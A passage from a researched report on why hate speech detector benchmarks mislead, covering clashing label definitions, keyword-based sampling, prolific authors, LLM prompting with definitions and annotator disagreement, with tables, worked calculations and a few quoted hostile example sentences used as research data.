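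They then compared the texts themselves by turning each one into a list of numbers based on its words, averaging the lists for each label and measuring the distances between the averages. Davidson's "hate speech" was closer to Jigsaw's "identity hate" than to Talat and Hovy's hate speech. Talat and Hovy's "sexism" was closer to Jigsaw's "toxic" than to the "misogynous" label in a dataset devoted to misogyny. Jigsaw's own labels were inconsistent. Identity hate was supposedly a kind of toxicity, yet 54 comments were labelled as identity hate but not as toxic. These distances also reflect topic and slang, so they can't isolate the effect of the definitions and are weaker evidence than the quoted guidelines.

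Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko (2020), in *On Cross-Dataset Generalization in Automatic Detection of Online Abuse*, measured how a detector trained on one label performs on data with other labels. They fine-tuned BERT on Wikipedia comments labelled toxic or normal and tested it on tweets from the Founta dataset and the Talat and Hovy dataset.

| Label of the tweets | Number of tweets | Share the detector got right |
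|---|---|---|
| Abusive | 27,150 | 94% |
| Hateful | 4,965 | 62% |
| Racist | 1,976 | 35% |
| Sexist | 3,430 | 26% |
| Normal | 53,851 | 96% |

The detector's macro-averaged F1 was as high as 0.90 because 72% of the tweets it was supposed to flag were abusive tweets, whose definition resembles that of toxic comments. It caught about 45% of the hateful, racist and sexist tweets combined.

Differences in subject matter also contributed to this, since Wikipedia editors and Twitter users argue about different things. When Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko removed the normal comments about Wikipedia business from the training data, the detector's recall rose from 62% to 67% for hateful tweets and from 26% to 30% for sexist ones. Those gains are small, but the experiment removed only one source of mismatch, so the remaining gap isn't all due to definitions.

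### What merging labels does to a score

To compare datasets with different labels, researchers often merge the labels into two. In *Bias and comparison framework for abusive language datasets*, Wich, Eder and colleagues (2021) reduced every dataset's labels to "neutral" and "abusive" because the field had no standard labelling scheme. Fortuna and colleagues combined Davidson's "hate speech" and "offensive" into "toxicity". But merging penalises a detector that follows the narrower definition.

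Of every 1,000 tweets in Davidson's dataset, about 58 are hate speech, 774 are offensive without being hate speech, and 168 are neither. Suppose a detector applies the dataset's definition perfectly and flags exactly those 58. On the original labels, its F1 is 100%. If someone merges hate speech and offensive language into one class, there are 832 tweets to find. The detector's precision is still 100%, but its recall falls to 7% (58 / 832) and its F1 to 13%. A program that flags all 1,000 tweets gets 83% precision, 100% recall and an F1 of 91% on these merged labels.

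A developer who went by that score would reject a perfect hate speech detector. Conversely, a perfect detector of offensive language, tested only on the hate speech label, flags all 832 tweets and has a precision of 7%. The GPT-5.1 test had a milder mismatch of this kind, between its prompt and its labels.

### Fourteen elements and three language models

Putting the definition of hate speech in a language model's prompt should remove one of the steps where the definition gets lost. To test this, Melis and colleagues first sorted the contents of their 20 definitions into 14 elements.

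The core consists of four elements: a form of communication, a target, problematic content (such as an insult or threat), and "addressed attributes", meaning the hostility relates to a characteristic the target's group supposedly shares. "You're an idiot" lacks the last of these, so it is only offensive, whereas "You're an idiot, like all deaf people" has all four. Another four elements add detail to these: fuller descriptions of the communication, the target and the problematic content, and a list of attributes. The remaining six are consequences for society, consequences for individuals, exceptions, a statement that hate can be implicit, examples, and references to law.

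A definition of hate speech that omits an attribute can leave a whole group unprotected. "Deaf people are too stupid to drive" counts as hate speech under Facebook's definition in the collection, which lists disability, but not under the one in the European Commission's code of conduct with technology companies, which covers only race, colour, religion, descent and national or ethnic origin.

Melis and colleagues combined these elements into definitions and put them in prompts for three fairly small models from 2022 to 2024: Llama 3 (8 billion parameters), Mistral (7 billion) and Flan-T5-XL. Each model used every definition to classify 3,901 texts from each of three datasets, 68% of them hateful. The researchers also tested each dataset's own definition and a prompt with no definition. The table shows macro-averaged F1 in percent.

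| Dataset | Model | No definition | Dataset's own | Best assembled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateCheck | Llama 3 | 84.8 | 76.7 | 80.1 |
| HateCheck | Mistral | 78.6 | 75.1 | 81.7 |
| HateCheck | Flan-T5 | 72.2 | 76.0 | 76.3 |
| Dynamically Generated | Llama 3 | 72.1 | 73.9 | 74.2 |
| Dynamically Generated | Mistral | 56.1 | 53.8 | 62.2 |
| Dynamically Generated | Flan-T5 | 61.0 | 62.4 | 64.2 |
| Measuring Hate Speech | Llama 3 | 75.9 | 74.2 | 74.7 |
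| Measuring Hate Speech | Mistral | 79.1 | 77.1 | 78.2 |
| Measuring Hate Speech | Flan-T5 | 74.2 | 74.8 | 75.5 |

Adding a dataset's own definition to the prompt improved results in only four of nine comparisons, three of them with Flan-T5, even though that definition is the closest thing to the rule behind the labels. Llama 3's score on HateCheck fell by eight points when the definition was added. Melis and colleagues suspect that HateCheck was in its training data, in which case its score without a definition partly reflects memorization. Mistral improved most when the definition mentioned implicit hate, while Flan-T5 improved with fuller descriptions of the core elements but not with further additions.

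The last column overstates how well the assembled definitions perform, because it shows the best of 16 for each model and dataset, picked after the test. Wording also affects the scores. Llama 3 scored 74.2 with the Measuring Hate Speech definition and 70.7 with Melis and colleagues' basic one, although they say the two contain the same elements. That difference is as large as many of the effects they attribute to adding or removing an element.

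Individual clauses in a definition did have some of the intended effects. Without a definition, Mistral misjudged 35% of HateCheck's misleading harmless cases. It misjudged 23% when given a definition that listed attributes and said that attacks on someone's personality or opinions are not hate speech. But it also missed more hate written in disguised spelling, so an operator who adds an exception to a policy needs to test what else changes.

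### Errors that no definition explains

Conflicting definitions can't explain some mistakes, because every reasonable definition gives the same answer. HateCheck includes replies that quote hate to condemn it, such as one calling anybody who says "I hate gay people" a bigot. Llama 3 scored highest of the three models on HateCheck when given no definition, yet it got 93.75% of these replies wrong. Melis and colleagues conclude that the models still rely on particular words and sentence patterns.

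A bachelor's thesis, *What Types of Hate Speech Samples Do LLMs Struggle With?* (Dragomir, 2026), offers similar evidence. It gave two small models from 2024, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, seven definitions drawn from platforms, law and theory. Overall performance changed little, and some errors persisted under all seven, especially where the meaning depended on context. Dragomir attributes these errors to the models' limitations, not just to ambiguous definitions. The thesis adds only a little evidence because it is a student project on two small models.

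An error that a model makes under every definition also has two possible causes. The model may misinterpret the text, or it may apply a notion of hate speech from its training instead of the definition it was given. Posts whose correct label changes with the definition, like the one about nursery teachers, could help distinguish these causes. A model that gives such a post the same label under the UN's definition and the Dynamically Generated guidelines isn't following at least one of them. These studies used models from 2024 or earlier, so they can't show whether newer ones, including those OpenAI built to apply a supplied policy, still make either mistake.

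### Whether the field needs a shared definition

Kiritchenko and Nejadgholi (2020), in *Towards Ethics by Design in Online Abusive Content Detection*, see a "pressing need to consolidate the field under a common framework". Without one, researchers can't pool labelled texts that were expensive to produce, and they can tell little from a detector's score on one benchmark about how it would perform on another. Their framework would replace the blurred categories with a record of whether each text concerns an individual or an identity group and how severe the abuse is. Annotators would compare texts and pick the more abusive ones, which Kiritchenko and Nejadgholi consider more reliable than sorting them into categories. Fortuna and colleagues more modestly ask dataset makers to reuse existing categories and justify any new ones.

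Wang and colleagues reject the search for one complete definition of hate speech. They draw on the sociologist Max Weber's idea of an ideal type, a deliberately simplified picture that a researcher makes to study something complicated. The researcher emphasises what they consider important and leaves other things out. A definition focused on slurs, for example, will miss antisemitic conspiracy theories told in coded language. Wang and colleagues want each dataset's makers to state their purpose, assumptions and values, and they want evaluations to fit that purpose.

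There are practical reasons to have more than one definition. Khurana and colleagues note that a detector built around Belgian law might have to treat language as a protected characteristic, which would make no sense in many other countries. Platforms also change their rules, including those on gender identity. And if the field used a single definition, every benchmark would leave out whatever that definition left out. For example, if the field had standardised on the European Commission's code of conduct, no benchmark would count hate against deaf people.

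But a statement of values doesn't make the labels match it, as the Measuring Hate Speech results on men show. It also doesn't let a buyer compare two detectors whose developers tested them on different datasets. The best answer so far is to share the components of a definition and let each user decide how to combine them. Khurana and colleagues did this with HateCheck by recording each case's target group, whether that group is dominant, how the text refers to it and what the text might incite. A researcher can then include or exclude men and recalculate the correct labels. This works well for short sentences written for a test, but with real posts, annotators would still have to agree on whether a remark about nursery teachers insults men.

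## Collecting examples by keyword

Before annotators can apply a definition of hate speech, someone has to choose the posts they will read. Most dataset makers do this by searching for particular words or hashtags, a method called keyword-based sampling. Wang and colleagues found it in 73 of the 135 datasets they surveyed, more than any other method. The method saves a lot of work, but it leaves out hate that uses other words and can teach a detector to react to the search terms themselves.

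### Why dataset makers search for words

At HateDay's average prevalence of 0.7%, annotators would have to read about 143,000 random tweets to find 1,000 hateful ones. If one in five posts containing a listed slur is hateful, they would have to read only 5,000 of those posts.

Some keyword lists consist of slurs, and others of topics that tend to attract abuse. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) describes how two widely used datasets began. Davidson's dataset came from a Twitter search for words in Hatebase, a crowdsourced lexicon of hate speech. Talat and Hovy collected 130,000 tweets containing any of 17 terms they considered hateful, and their final dataset has 16,849 labelled tweets.

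Dataset makers also look where they expect to find abuse. In Wang and colleagues' survey, 26 datasets contain posts sent to particular pages or accounts, and 25 contain posts written by particular users. The makers of 47 datasets combined several methods. All these choices depend on what the makers already know. *Overview of the HASOC track at FIRE 2020* (2021) points out that a search may limit a dataset to the topics and words its makers remembered to include.

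### What a keyword-built test set leaves out

Suppose people write 7,000 hateful posts on a forum, and 2,000 of them contain a word on a researcher's list. A detector does well on those 2,000 and badly on the other 5,000.

| Hateful posts | Number | Detector flags | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a listed word | 2,000 | 1,900 | 95% |
| Without a listed word | 5,000 | 500 | 10% |
| All | 7,000 | 2,400 | 34% |

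If the researcher builds a test set by searching for the listed words, every hateful post in it comes from the first row. The test reports 95% recall, but the true figure is 34%. As with target groups, true recall is a weighted average:

true recall = c × (recall with a listed word) + (1 − c) × (recall without one)

Here c, the share of hateful posts that contain a listed word, is 2/7. The test measures only one of the formula's three quantities, the 95%. Adding more posts from the same search makes that estimate more precise but gives no information about the other two. If the detector improved enough to catch every hateful post with a listed word, measured recall would be 100%, but true recall would rise to only 36%.

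The keyword search also selected the harmless posts in the test set, so they all contain a listed word. This probably makes them harder to classify than ordinary posts, so the test may overstate the false positive rate, in addition to overstating recall.

For *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021), Rahman, Murthy and colleagues built a dataset of tweets without using a word list. They fine-tuned BERT (2018) on part of it and split the test results by whether a tweet contained a word from two online lists of slurs and swear words. BERT wrongly flagged 17% of the harmless tweets with a listed word and 4% of those without. It caught 65 of the 119 hateful tweets with a listed word, but only 4 of the 15 without. Fifteen tweets are too few to measure recall well, so the difference in false alarms is stronger evidence that listed words influenced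 the model.

Nobody knows the value of c for a whole platform. In Rahman and colleagues' dataset, about 87% of the hateful tweets contained a listed word, which would make the problem far smaller than in the invented example. That figure is probably too high for Twitter as a whole, because the programs that picked the dataset's tweets were trained mostly on older, keyword-collected data. The lists are also so broad that about two-thirds of all the test tweets, and most of the harmless ones, contained a listed word. A researcher with a short list of slurs would miss much more of the hate.

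### What a detector learns from the search

Developers often fine-tune detectors on data from the same kind of search. If nine in ten training posts with a certain slur are hateful, a detector can classify nine in ten of them correctly by flagging them all, without using the rest of the text. *Learning from the Worst* (Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues, 2020) cites several studies in which models treated slurs as hateful however people used them. Such a model will flag a post that quotes a slur to object to it.

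Detectors can also pick up words that have nothing to do with hate. Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, demonstrated this with six datasets of abusive language, a broader category than hate speech. They looked for the words most closely associated with abuse in each dataset, using a measure called pointwise mutual information:

PMI(word, abuse) = log [ P(abuse, given the word) / P(abuse) ]

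The value is zero if posts with the word are abusive as often as other posts, and positive if they are abusive more often. In the Founta dataset, which is close to a random sample of Twitter, the ten highest-scoring words were all insults, slurs or swear words. In Talat and Hovy's dataset, the top four were "commentator", "comedian", "football" and "announcer". The keyword search had returned many sexist tweets about women commentating on football, but few ordinary tweets about sport.

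To test how this affects a detector, Wiegand and colleagues trained fastText (2017), a simple, fast text classifier, on Talat and Hovy's data and ran it on 500 random tweets containing "football" or "sport". It flagged 70% of them as abusive, although at most 5% were, so its precision on these tweets was no higher than about 7%. Relying on topic words in this way can also make a detector look good at recognising implicit hate. For example, it may correctly label a sexist remark about commentators that contains no insult, but only because the remark mentions football.

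In a second experiment, Wiegand and colleagues deleted words from the dataset before training and testing. Macro-averaged F1 fell from 80.5% to 74.7% when they removed 25 topic words that seemed unrelated to abuse, and to 76.3% when they instead removed the 17 search terms. Even the search terms had become clues to the label, since tweets with "WomenAgainstFeminism" tended to be abusive and tweets with "gamergate" did not. Most of the score remained, but they chose the 25 words from only the 100 most strongly associated with abuse, so other misleading words were still in the data.

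Identity terms can become warning signs in the same way. In a 2012 dataset by Warner and Hirschberg, almost 80% of the 256 mentions of "Jew" were in abusive posts, while only 14% of all posts were abusive. "Hollywood" and "CBS" were also among the most predictive words, because of the antisemitic claim that Jews control the American media. In a dataset of Facebook posts, common Arabic names such as Nahid were strongly associated with abuse. A detector trained on data like this is likely to flag harmless posts by the people it should protect. The early version of Perspective API had this kind of fault, giving high scores to harmless sentences containing "homosexual".

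### When two users write most of the hate

A few prolific users can dominate a dataset, and a detector may then learn to recognise their favourite phrases and subjects. Wiegand and colleagues found that two accounts had written more than 70% of the sexist tweets in Talat and Hovy's dataset, and a single account had written 99% of the racist ones.

In *Hate Speech Detection is Not as Easy as You May Think*, Arango, Pérez and Poblete (2019) could still download 14,949 of the tweets in late 2018, and found that two users had written 65% of the hateful ones. They calculated that a program that only recognised these two users would have an F1 of 87%.

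Arango and colleagues re-examined two neural network detectors, published by Badjatiya and colleagues in 2017 and by Agrawal and Awekar in 2018, whose reported F1 scores on this dataset were above 90%. Part of that performance came from mistakes unrelated to sampling. Badjatiya's team had used the whole dataset, including the test tweets and their labels, to learn numerical representations of words. Agrawal and Awekar had duplicated hateful tweets before splitting the data, so copies of the same tweet ended up in both the training and test sets. Arango and colleagues corrected these mistakes and then ran harder tests. The table shows macro-averaged F1 in percent.

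| Test | Badjatiya (2017) | Agrawal and Awekar (2018) |
|---|---|---|
| Original method | 93.1 | 94.5 |
| Mistake corrected | 73.1 | 79.6 |
| Tested on users absent from the training data | 43.9 | 34.9 |
| Tested on HatEval | 47.5 | 47.2 |
| Tested on HatEval after changing the training data | 51.6 | 54.1 |

The first two rows use three labels (sexist, racist and neither), while the others use two (hateful and not hateful). The test on unseen users is the best evidence that the detectors had learned to recognise authors, because the tweets came from the same collection and had the same kind of labels. Badjatiya's detector found 15% of the hateful tweets by unseen users, and Agrawal and Awekar's found 3.5%. The drop on HatEval is harder to interpret because that dataset uses a different definition of hate speech.

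For the last row, Arango and colleagues kept at most 250 tweets per user for each label and added hateful tweets from Davidson's dataset. The new training set was half the size of the old one. F1 for the hateful tweets in HatEval rose from about 21% to 53% for one detector and 62% for the other. Those figures make the detectors look better than they are, because 42% of HatEval is hateful and a program that flagged every tweet would score 59%. Much of the gain came from flagging more tweets. Macro-averaged F1, which also counts performance on harmless tweets, rose by only four and seven points. Because the researchers limited tweets per user and added new data at the same time, we also can't tell how much each change contributed.

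### The same comparison within one source

Wiegand and colleagues also trained fastText on each of their six datasets and tested it on the others. Macro-averaged F1 was between 70% and 86% among the three datasets closest to random samples. It was between 49% and 69% whenever the training or test data came from one of the three datasets that focused on chosen topics. Wiegand and colleagues attributed the gap to sampling, but the datasets also came from different websites, and their makers used different guidelines. Yin and Zubiaga note that other researchers have attributed good transfer between datasets to a high share of abusive posts or to the quality and amount of labelling.

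Razo and Kübler (2020), in *Investigating Sampling Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, removed the difference in source by applying both sampling methods to the same collection. They used two collections that Jigsaw released for its competitions, one of comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages and one from Civil Comments, a commenting platform for news sites. From each, they drew three random samples of 20,000 posts and three samples of the same size made up of posts containing topic words such as "immigration", "muslim" and "feminism". For Civil Comments, they added samples of posts that mentioned "Trump". They trained and tested a support vector machine, an older type of classifier, on each sample separately.

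| Source | Sampling | Share abusive | F1 on abusive posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | Random | 9.5% | 65.6% |
| Wikipedia | Many topic words | 6.2% | 52.0% |
| Civil Comments | Random | 8.1% | 33.7% |
| Civil Comments | Many topic words | 9.3% | 28.9% |
| Civil Comments | "Trump" only | 13.6% | 38.9% |

Switching from random sampling to sampling by many topic words lowered F1 by 14 points on Wikipedia and 5 on Civil Comments. F1 differed by 32 points between the two random samples, so the source of the text mattered more than the sampling method. The choice of topic also mattered, since the classifier did better on the "Trump" posts than on random ones. Searching by topic did not reliably find more abuse, and on Wikipedia it found less.

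Razo and Kübler also cast doubt on one of Wiegand and colleagues' explanations, that topic searches gather more implicit abuse. Wiegand and colleagues had counted a post as explicit if it contained a word from a large, automatically extended lexicon of abusive words, but that lexicon matched 77% of the harmless posts in the random Wikipedia sample. With a list of 151 words that native speakers had checked, 64% of the abusive posts in that sample were explicit, compared with 65% in the topic sample. In Civil Comments, the topic samples contained more explicit abuse than the random ones.

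The evidence for shortcuts still holds. Razo and Kübler trained and tested within the same sample, so they didn't check whether a classifier trained on posts about immigration flags harmless ones elsewhere. The football test checked something similar, and its result doesn't depend on comparing one website with another. The concentration of authors in Talat and Hovy's dataset was also counted directly. But we can no longer infer from a dataset's sampling method how well a detector will score on it. The two Jigsaw collections weren't purely random samples either. To gather more abuse, the makers of the Wikipedia collection added comments by users blocked for personal attacks.

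### Other ways to find hateful posts

Random sampling is the only method that directly shows how much hate a word list misses, but it is expensive. Rahman and colleagues paid about $5,000 to have three crowd workers label each of 9,667 tweets, or roughly 52 cents a tweet. At that rate, finding 1,000 hateful tweets would cost about $74,000 in a random sample if 0.7% of tweets are hateful, but less than $4,000 at the 14% share in their dataset.

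They reached 14% by pooling, a method that builders of test collections for search engines have used for decades. They began with a large random collection of tweets and trained five kinds of classifier on each of five older datasets, giving 25 models. They pooled every tweet that at least one model scored above a threshold, then drew a random sample from the pool for labelling. Taking only the highest-scoring tweets would have found more hate but with less variety. The method also kept a few users from dominating the dataset. Only seven of the 9,534 users had more than two tweets in it.

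Pooling doesn't remove the influence of keywords. At least four of the five older datasets were built using keyword searches, so hate unlike anything in those datasets was less likely to enter the pool. The models can still find some tweets without slurs, because they learn from every word in the training data, not only the search terms. HASOC 2020 used a single model trained on earlier datasets. Hate was so rare in German that finding enough required processing an entire month of archived tweets.

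Active learning depends less on older datasets. Annotators label a few starting examples, and a model trains on them. The model then picks the tweet it rates most likely to be hateful, the annotators label it, and the model trains again. In Rahman and colleagues' simulation, this method found about 80% of the hateful tweets with half of the collection labelled. But they ran the simulation only on tweets that pooling had already selected, and the starting examples can also introduce bias.

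Dataset makers can also repair a dataset that was collected by keyword. Wiegand and colleagues suggest adding random tweets that contain the misleading words, such as "football", since nearly all of these will be harmless. They also recommend limiting the number of posts per author. Both repairs are easy, but the first works only for misleading words that somebody has noticed, and neither adds hate that the original search missed.

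Vidgen and colleagues had people write the examples for the Dynamically Generated Hate Speech Dataset instead of searching for them. They first trained RoBERTa (2019) on 11 public datasets with 468,928 texts. Trained annotators then wrote texts designed to make the model give the wrong label, and other annotators checked them. The researchers retrained the model on the new texts and repeated the process for four rounds, ending with 41,255 texts, 54% of them hateful.

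From the second round on, half of the texts were minimal edits that reversed the correct label. An annotator might turn an attack on gay people into "It's wonderful having gay people round here", or replace "black people" with "the local council". A model that relies on the word "gay" or on a particular insult gets one of the two versions wrong, so training on such pairs discourages that reliance.

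The annotators fooled the first model with 54.7% of their texts and the last with 27.7%, even though they had become better at fooling models. Accuracy on HateCheck rose from 60% to 95%, but this is weaker evidence than it looks, because the annotators had received a list of known weaknesses in detectors and HateCheck tests for similar ones. The annotators' texts and HateCheck's cases were also all written to test detectors, so neither result measures how well the model would do on ordinary posts.

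This method required 20 annotators, paid £16 an hour over four months, and software that showed them how the model classified their texts as they wrote. In the second round, some annotators filled in the same sentence pattern with one group after another, which made the texts too easy to learn, so the researchers banned the practice. Performance also dropped substantially on texts by annotators whose work was not in the training data, the same problem that Arango and colleagues had found with Twitter users. Vidgen and colleagues therefore took about half of each test set from such annotators. Khurana and colleagues found that detectors trained on the dataset still treated the word "white" as a sign of hate.

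### Whether newer detectors still rely on keywords

A general language model that classifies posts using a written policy hasn't been fine-tuned on a keyword-collected dataset, so it may not have learned that dataset's shortcuts. But a keyword-collected test set can still overstate the model's recall, because it leaves out hateful posts that contain none of the keywords.

The evidence that detectors rely on keywords comes mainly from older systems. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) audited five commercial moderation services with five million queries based on four datasets. The services often relied on identity terms such as "black" to predict hate speech, and all missed implicit hate, though OpenAI's and Amazon's did slightly better than the others. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) describes a harmless meme that LLaVA-7B (2023) and Claude 3 Haiku (2024) both labelled hateful, and attributes the mistake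 to the word "Jewish". That is a single example, and a model's stated reasons don't prove what caused its label.

Other results suggest that language models fail in different ways. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested several models on the same set of about 1,400 texts, half of them harmful. Llama 3.1 8B (2024) flagged 85% of the harmless texts, while OLMo 2 7B (2024) missed 54% of the harmful ones, including a statement that called for excluding people but contained no slur. The newer gpt-5.4-mini (2026) flagged 10% of the harmless texts and missed 19% of the harmful ones. The texts cover many kinds of harm besides hate, and Hu did not vary individual words, so the results can't show whether keywords caused the errors.

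A more direct test changes one word and keeps the rest of the sentence. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, did this with 421 sentence patterns from HateCheck, each filled in with seven groups. In September 2026 they ran four current language models on all of HateCheck: DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash. Balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on hateful and on harmless cases, was at least 95% for all four, so each model was right about at least 90% of the harmless cases. In 2020, Perspective API's toxicity score was right about only 48% of them, according to Vidgen and colleagues.

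Neutral identity terms caused few of the remaining false alarms. GLM wrongly flagged 10.4% of the harmless cases about Black people, versus at most 3.6% for any other group, but 8 of those 13 errors involved reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes for only some groups. On identical harmless sentences, GLM's error rate for Black people was 3.6 points above the average for the other groups. MiniMax wrongly flagged 27 of the 173 cases that quote or mention hate to challenge it. Offensive words therefore still mislead some 2026 models, although the old problem of false alarms over words like "gay" or "Muslim" has largely disappeared in these four, at least on short test sentences. HateCheck has been public for years, so it may have been in the models' training data.

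Swapping the group still changed some labels, but mostly by causing models to miss hate. Hy4 gave inconsistent labels for 10.5% of the hateful sentence patterns. It flagged "I really can't stand trans people like you" but not the same sentence about women, which it described as personal dislike. On otherwise identical sentences, Hy4 missed hate against women 8.3 points more often than hate against the other groups, and DeepSeek missed it 4.4 points more often. Adding HateCheck's definition of hate speech, which lists sex as a protected characteristic, to the prompt narrowed these gaps only slightly, by amounts that could be due to chance.

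## Disagreement between the people who label the data

Annotators often disagree about whether a post is hateful. Dataset makers usually keep only the majority label, so a post that split the annotators two to one looks the same in the benchmark as one they all agreed on. If a detector gives a split post the outvoted annotator's label, its answer counts as an error.

### From three votes to one label

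Suppose someone posts "Deaf people hear perfectly well when you mention money." Three annotators must label it hateful, offensive or normal. One chooses hateful, because the post implies that deaf people as a group are faking. The other two see a tasteless joke and choose offensive. The dataset keeps only the majority label, offensive. If a researcher later merges the labels into "hateful" and "not hateful", the post becomes "not hateful", and a detector that flags it is scored as making a false positive.

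Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2020) had crowd workers label *HateXplain*, a dataset of 20,148 posts from Twitter and the social network Gab. They tried out 621 workers, kept 253, and had three of them label each post. For 919 posts, the three workers each chose a different label, and the researchers left those posts out of their analysis.

In the survey by Wang and colleagues, the makers of 48 of the 135 datasets settled disagreements by simple majority vote. Others brought in extra annotators (27 datasets), held meetings to resolve disputes (8) or threw out the disputed texts (9). Wang and colleagues point out that using a majority vote means assuming that a correct label exists and that the majority finds it. This assumption is reasonable for deciding whether a photo contains a cat, since a lone dissenter has probably made a mistake, but less so for judging the joke about deaf people.

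Voting can also give a dataset contradictory labels. As Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021) explain in *Dealing with Disagreements*, different annotators usually label different posts, so two posts with the same phrase may get opposite labels only because different people judged them. Even if each annotator was consistent, a detector trained on the majority labels has only the contradictory labels to learn from.

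### Why raw agreement looks high

The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of posts that annotators label the same way, but it is misleading when hate is rare. Suppose two annotators read the same 1,000 posts and each marks 20 as hateful, but they both mark only 10 of the same posts. They agree on 980 posts, or 98%, but on only 10 of the 30 that at least one of them marked as hateful.

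Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this by comparing the disagreement with what chance would produce:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

Observed disagreement is the share of pairs of labels for the same post that differ, here 20 / 1,000, or 2%. Expected disagreement is the share that would differ if someone reassigned all the labels to the posts at random. Of the 2,000 labels, 40 are "hateful", so expected disagreement is 2 × (40 / 2,000) × (1,960 / 1,999), or 3.9%. Alpha is 1 − 0.020 / 0.039, or about 0.49. If half of the labels were "hateful", expected disagreement would be about 50%, and the same 98% agreement would give an alpha of 0.96.

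Davidson's dataset has the same problem. In *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) note that its reported agreement was 92%. But only 5% of the tweets were labeled hate speech by a majority of annotators, and only 1.3% by all of them. So at least one annotator disagreed with about three-quarters of the hate speech labels.

Krippendorff's alpha measures how much annotators agree beyond what chance would produce. Content analysts usually want an alpha of at least 0.8 and draw only tentative conclusions from values between about 0.67 and 0.8. The HateXplain dataset has an alpha of 0.46, which Mathew and colleagues describe as much higher than in other hate speech datasets. Alpha treats annotators as interchangeable, so you can't tell from a low value whether they were careless, had vague instructions or held different views.

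### When the target group is outvoted

Suppose 10% of the annotators in a pool are deaf, and the dataset's makers draw three at random for each post. Deaf annotators form a majority if two or three of the three are deaf:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

Deaf people form the majority on 2.8% of three-person panels, and 72.9% of these panels have no deaf member. Adding annotators usually reduces the effect of random mistakes, but it makes this imbalance worse. Going from three annotators to five raises the chance that a panel includes a deaf person from 27% to 41%, but lowers the chance of a deaf majority to 0.9%.

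The makeup of a panel affects its labels only if the groups judge differently, and the effect grows with the difference. Suppose 90% of deaf annotators and 30% of hearing ones would call the joke about money hateful. Random panels of three would then label it hateful about 30% of the time, while panels of three deaf annotators would do so 97% of the time.

### The disputes in HateXplain

In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) re-examined the individual votes in HateXplain. Annotators disagreed about 48.7% of the 15,383 training posts. This excludes the 919 posts that received three different labels, so slightly more than half of the whole dataset is disputed.

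For most of the 950 disputed posts in the test set, annotators disagreed about whether anything was wrong with the post, since 57.4% had at least one vote for "normal". The other 42.6% had only "hateful" and "offensive" votes. Muhumuza and colleagues nevertheless conclude that disagreement concentrates on the line between those two labels, which is the line they examine most closely. Posts with an offensive majority were disputed most often (68%, against 51% for hateful and 36% for normal). That is partly to be expected, because "offensive" lies between the other two labels and can be confused with either.

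When Muhumuza and colleagues fine-tuned BERT (2018) on the majority labels, it correctly classified 80% of the posts on which annotators had agreed and 58% of the disputed ones. Its overall accuracy of 69% does not show this difference. A dataset maker who removed the disputed posts could report 80% accuracy for the same detector.

Part of this gap comes from the scoring, which compares predictions for disputed posts with the disputed labels. Suppose every post in a test set were equally contested, so that 60% of all possible annotators would choose hateful and 40% offensive. A detector that always answered "hateful" would give the answer most people would give. Some panels of three annotators would be unanimous by chance, and 0.6³ / (0.6³ + 0.4³), or 77%, of those would choose hateful. Among the split panels, only 60% would have a majority for hateful. The detector would therefore score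 17 points lower on the disputed posts, although its answers to them are just as good.

Real posts vary in how contested they are, so this example doesn't show how much of the 22-point gap in HateXplain comes from annotator disagreement and how much from the detector's weaknesses. Separating the two would take many more than three votes per post. Still, a low score on disputed posts is weak evidence of a bad detector. The BERT model's label matched the outvoted annotator's on 29% of the disputed posts, so many of its errors were labels that one of the three annotators had also chosen.

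### Carelessness or different standards

HateXplain also records which words each annotator highlighted to justify a label, and Muhumuza and colleagues used these highlights to check whether annotators disagreed because they had misread the posts. They measured overlap as the number of words both annotators highlighted divided by the number highlighted by at least one of them. For posts disputed between hateful and offensive, average overlap was 0.59 for pairs of annotators who chose different labels and 0.57 for pairs who chose the same one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Some pairs highlighted exactly the same words and still chose different labels.

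This suggests that annotators noticed the same thing but applied different standards when labeling it. But a careless annotator would probably also highlight the most obvious slur, then pick a label hastily. Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge that three votes per post are too few to distinguish differing standards from mistakes.

Other evidence suggests that many labels are mistakes. For *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025), two researchers reviewed the 597 of 1,922 HateXplain test posts that a new detector had apparently got wrong. They considered 335 of the labels (56.1%) problematic, including "normal" labels on posts that demeaned an identity group. If the detector was right about all 335, its accuracy was 86% rather than 69%. But the researchers reviewed only posts where the detector disagreed with the label, so they would have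 missed any wrong labels that the detector reproduced. They also replaced the judgment of three people with their own, and they may have applied different standards.

Gordon, Zhou and colleagues tried to remove annotators' mistakes statistically. Some datasets ask annotators the same question twice, which shows how often people contradict themselves. The researchers used this to estimate the answer each annotator would give most often if asked repeatedly. They then compared a detector's output with every annotator's stable answer instead of with one majority label. On Jigsaw's toxicity data, where models had reached an AUC of 0.95, a hypothetical detector that predicted every majority label correctly would score only 0.73. The same correction made little difference to tasks such as recognising objects in photos.

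When researchers score detectors against individual people's votes, the 0.73 limit applies to any detector that gives everyone the same answer, even a 2026 language model that was never fine-tuned on those votes. Scoring against majority labels hides this limit, so a detector can appear nearly perfect while a large minority of readers disagree with its decisions.

### Who disagrees, and why

Majority voting would at least be fair to every group if the outvoted annotators were a random selection of people. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) tested whether that selection is random. They asked 641 Americans to rate how offensive and how racist 15 posts were and then to answer questions about their beliefs. Five of the posts were hostile to Black people without using slurs, such as "I don't like black doctors, it's just my preference".

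The table shows how strongly each characteristic correlated with rating those five posts as racist. A correlation of 0 means no relationship, and 1 or −1 means a perfect one.

| Annotator's characteristic | Correlation with racism rating |
|---|---|
| Believes hate speech does harm | 0.53 |
| Altruism | 0.44 |
| Conservative politics | −0.44 |
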